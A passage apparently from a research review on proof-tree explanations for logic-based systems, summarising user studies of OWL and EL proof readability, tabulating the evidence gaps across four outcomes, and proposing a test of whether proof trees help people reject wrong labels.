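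By analogy, a medical proof tree might help more if each leaf linked to its entry in the patient's record. A physician could then discover that nobody had asked about pregnancy. The links would help less when a rule is missing, as in Olga's case, where every recorded fact is true.

### The evidence for proof trees

Research on proofs themselves has mostly looked at which proofs people prefer and how the proofs are shaped. In *On the Eve of True Explainability for OWL Ontologies* (2022), ten people compared different proofs of the same conclusion. All of them often worked with description logics, a family of formal languages for defining concepts. In one comparison, six found a proof that skips some intermediate steps easier to understand, one preferred the detailed proof, and three saw no difference. In another task, with different proofs, the detailed proof was among the ones participants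 found easier.

*The Shape of EL Proofs* (2025) compares proofs by computed measures such as depth and how much they branch. Shallow proofs need less scrolling when drawn as trees, while proofs that use each statement soon after deriving it may be easier to read as a list. These suggestions about readability are reasonable, but no readers took part in the measurements.

The table sets out how far the experiments cover each of the four outcomes.

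| Outcome | Closest evidence for proof trees | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | Ten users compared proofs, and xclingo's readers rated its explanations | Ratings of trees with exceptions by people without training in logic |
| Accepting | Auditors judged advice that came with explanations, including traces | A comparison of how people respond to right and wrong advice |
| Predicting | Xclingo's readers classified new plants | A group without explanations, and rules that use negation as failure |
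| Noticing errors | None of these experiments measured it with proof trees | A test that includes valid proofs of wrong predictions |

Researchers could use the census program for that last test. They could show some participants only its labels and others the labels with their proof trees, then count how often each group rejected wrong labels and correct ones. The participants would need some information that the program lacks, because it produces identical trees for identical records.
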